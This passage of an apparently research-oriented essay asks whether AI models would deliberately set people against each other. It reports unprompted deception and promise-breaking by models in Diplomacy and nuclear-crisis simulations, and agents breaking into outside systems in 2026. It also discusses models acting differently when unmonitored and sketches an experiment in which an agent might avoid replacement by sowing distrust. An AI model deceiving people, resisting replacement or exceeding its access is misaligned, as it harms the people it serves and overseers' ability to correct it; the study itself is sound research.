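Picking the worse of two ready-made answers is much easier than planning a conflict. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour of their models "non-goal-directed", and Owain Evans, who supervised the work, told Quanta Magazine that the models were "not coherent". Starting a conflict takes many steps toward the same goal. If a model turned hostile on a random 20% of its steps, it would take ten hostile steps in a row only about once in ten million attempts. An agent that reads its own notes might be more consistent, because one hostile plan in the notes could lead to another.

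The models may not have become hostile. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the extra training broke the restraints OpenAI had added, so the model wrote more like an ordinary person on the internet. When the critics asked their copy of the model what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would make kindness and understanding mandatory. One of the original researchers replied that training on safe code had also made models less coherent but had not made them misaligned, so general damage can't be the whole explanation. The critics accept that their theory doesn't explain every result.

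Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers. A question about dividing people might also draw bad answers, but none of Betley's eight standard questions is about that.

### Seven players and no permanent friends

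Games are a better test than questions of whether a model will turn its rivals against one another, because the model has to act and its rivals respond. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power. They negotiate, often in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended province requires support from another unit. A player who gets two neighbours to fight can take land from both.

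Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play the board game Diplomacy. They tracked the promises of four models over eight games each and found that the models broke 35% to 51% of them on average. The models were most likely to keep promises to stay neutral. They broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, more than any other kind.

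The broken promises to join an attack on a neighbour matter most here, because they may leave two of the player's rivals fighting each other. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Model | Promises to join an attack, as a share of all promises | Share of those broken | Broken attack promises, as a share of all promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 47.9% | 61.6% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 25.6% | 62.3% | 16% |
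| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.2% | 59.8% | 15% |
| Mistral-Small | 5.4% | 78.1% | 4% |

These figures don't measure how often the models meant to start a fight. Many of the broken promises may have been unintentional. In the team's main tests, the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and the researchers counted a failure to provide promised help as a broken promise. They also warned each model in its instructions that it would not see the full negotiations when it chose its moves, so it may have forgotten some of what it had agreed to.

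One of Duffy and colleagues' games contains a possible example of a model setting two rivals against each other without being told to. Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, was about to lose its last territory to Russia, played by OpenAI's o3. It accepted defeat and, as a final gesture, told Russia that Italy had betrayed Turkey and was now vulnerable. This could have led Russia to attack Italy, but Turkey was leaving the game and had nothing to gain. Duffy and colleagues did not count how often models set rivals against each other unprompted, and nobody appears to have published such a count.

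In a separate test, the researchers did tell a model to win over its opponents or turn them against each other, in a game where all six other powers regarded it as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But the researchers measured only whether the opponents became less hostile to the model, not whether they turned against each other. A small model, Mistral-Small, played all six opponents, and a more capable model might have been harder to fool.

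In the main tests, the highest-scoring model, o3, usually stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these good relations held it back, because it tended not to take land from its allies. When they banned negotiation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points.

The models' aggression came partly from their instructions. Under the standard prompt, each model had orders to "Achieve world domination" and expand aggressively. When the researchers made the prompts more forceful, the share of the time that Mistral-Small left its units standing still fell from 59% to 24%. A model that breaks promises under such orders may be playing the game well, and could behave differently when helping two real companies negotiate.

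### Simulated crises

A hostile AI that wanted a war would have to work through governments, so several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary ones. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight countries that could negotiate, trade, form alliances or attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that several models tended to escalate, and also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

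Rivera's team scored each country by the severity of its own actions, so the scores would reflect a war between two countries but not whether a third had persuaded them to fight. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on the same design to study legal and moral harm in military decisions.

In Payne's own experiment, three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models tried to deceive each other without being told to. One reasoned that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks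 were rare but did happen.

An AI would need to deceive people in order to divide them, so this unprompted deception is relevant. However, a game that asks for a public signal and a separate private action practically invites a bluff. It also has only two players, which leaves nobody to divide. In a game with *n* players, the number of pairs of rivals that one player could set against each other is

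**(n − 1)(n − 2) / 2**

The number of pairs of other players that one player could turn against each other is zero in Payne's game, 15 in Diplomacy and 21 in Rivera's simulation with eight countries. Rivera's design would therefore be a good place to look for attempts to divide rivals, if researchers scored the messages as well as the attacks.

Payne also found that a deadline can greatly change a model's behavior. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline. It had seemed passive, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat and time was running out. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon is in a similar position, so tests without time pressure may lead us to overestimate its patience.

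*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Arms control may be a good place to look for attempts to divide states, because an AI adviser that wanted two states to fight could start by undermining their agreements.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories broke into outside organisations' computer systems while pursuing tasks people had given them. These agents included the OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face and the agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Their actions were mostly technical. They were misaligned, but nobody has reported that any of them aimed to harm people.

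ChaosGPT had openly hostile goals and achieved nothing, while agents with ordinary tasks got into real organisations' systems. This is largely because the agents ran on 2026 models, which were far more capable. Even so, hostile statements would have been a poor predictor of which AI would cause trouble.

The agents mostly got past obstacles by technical means. The clearest exception is the agent that invented a supporter to put pressure on a software maintainer, though it also broke into a maintainer's email. This pattern may not show that AI agents prefer technical means, because some of the best-documented incidents come from cybersecurity tests, where the task itself called for hacking. An agent given the job of winning an election might use rumours as readily as these agents used software flaws.

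There are also too few cases to rule much out. The institute's agents took unauthorised action in ten runs. Even if none of those runs involved turning people against each other, the true rate among such runs could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Investigators were also looking mainly for intrusions, and a security log might not have shown that an agent had made two maintainers distrust each other.

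### What a better experiment would measure

When an AI in one of these studies seems hostile, the hostility may come from text it was trained on. In the film *Terminator 2*, the computer Skynet fires American missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that Betley's models named Skynet when researchers asked about inspiring AIs from science fiction. A model that proposed starting a nuclear war might just be repeating the film's plot. Newer models may also have been trained on Clymer's story about U3, or on essays about whether an AI would divide people.

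A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vaugrante and colleagues cite earlier research in which models behaved as expected under observation and differently when they seemed to be unmonitored. Test results could therefore be too reassuring if a hostile model recognised the test and hid its plans, or too alarming if a harmless model acted hostile because the test seemed to call for it.

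A better experiment would give an AI agent an ordinary job and never mention conflict. The agent might pass messages between two departments that must both agree before anyone can replace it. It could avoid being replaced by doing good work, bypassing a technical control, or making the departments distrust each other. Actors or other AI systems could play the staff so nobody would be harmed. Researchers would then change the rules so a quarrel no longer helped the agent, and make the setting look more like a story.

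| Why the agent might cause quarrels | If quarrels stop helping it | If the setting looks more like a story |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | It mostly stops | Little change |
| It values conflict itself | It continues | Little change |
| It repeats fiction | Little change | It causes more quarrels |
| It passes on messages carelessly | Little change | Little change |

The agent that values conflict and the careless one would look alike on the first test. To tell them apart, researchers could penalize the agent for quarrels or give it clearer instructions about accuracy. A careless agent should improve, while one that wanted conflict might accept the penalty or find another way to cause conflict.

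The main measure would be how often the agent gives one department a false or misleading reason to distrust the other. True and relevant warnings should not count. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) is a starting point because it studies the tactics people and models use in their messages, whereas much earlier work looked mainly at who won. Researchers should also check whether the departments trust each other less afterwards and whether they can still agree to replace the agent, since the persuasion experiments on people showed that changing what someone thinks doesn't always change what they do.

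If an agent deliberately caused quarrels in only 1% of runs, researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They would need about as many runs of each version of the experiment to have a good chance of telling a 1% rate from a 5% rate. This is affordable, since Duffy and colleagues paid about $250 for 20 full games of Diplomacy with o3, and 300 games would have cost less than $4,000 at that rate.

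Researchers would also have to vary how much the job looked like a test. They could base some runs on real office records and make others obviously artificial, then compare the agent's behaviour and read its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. If the agent set the departments against each other only in the realistic runs, and only when it gained from their quarrel, that would be much better evidence of a division strategy than a chatbot's list of dark fantasies.
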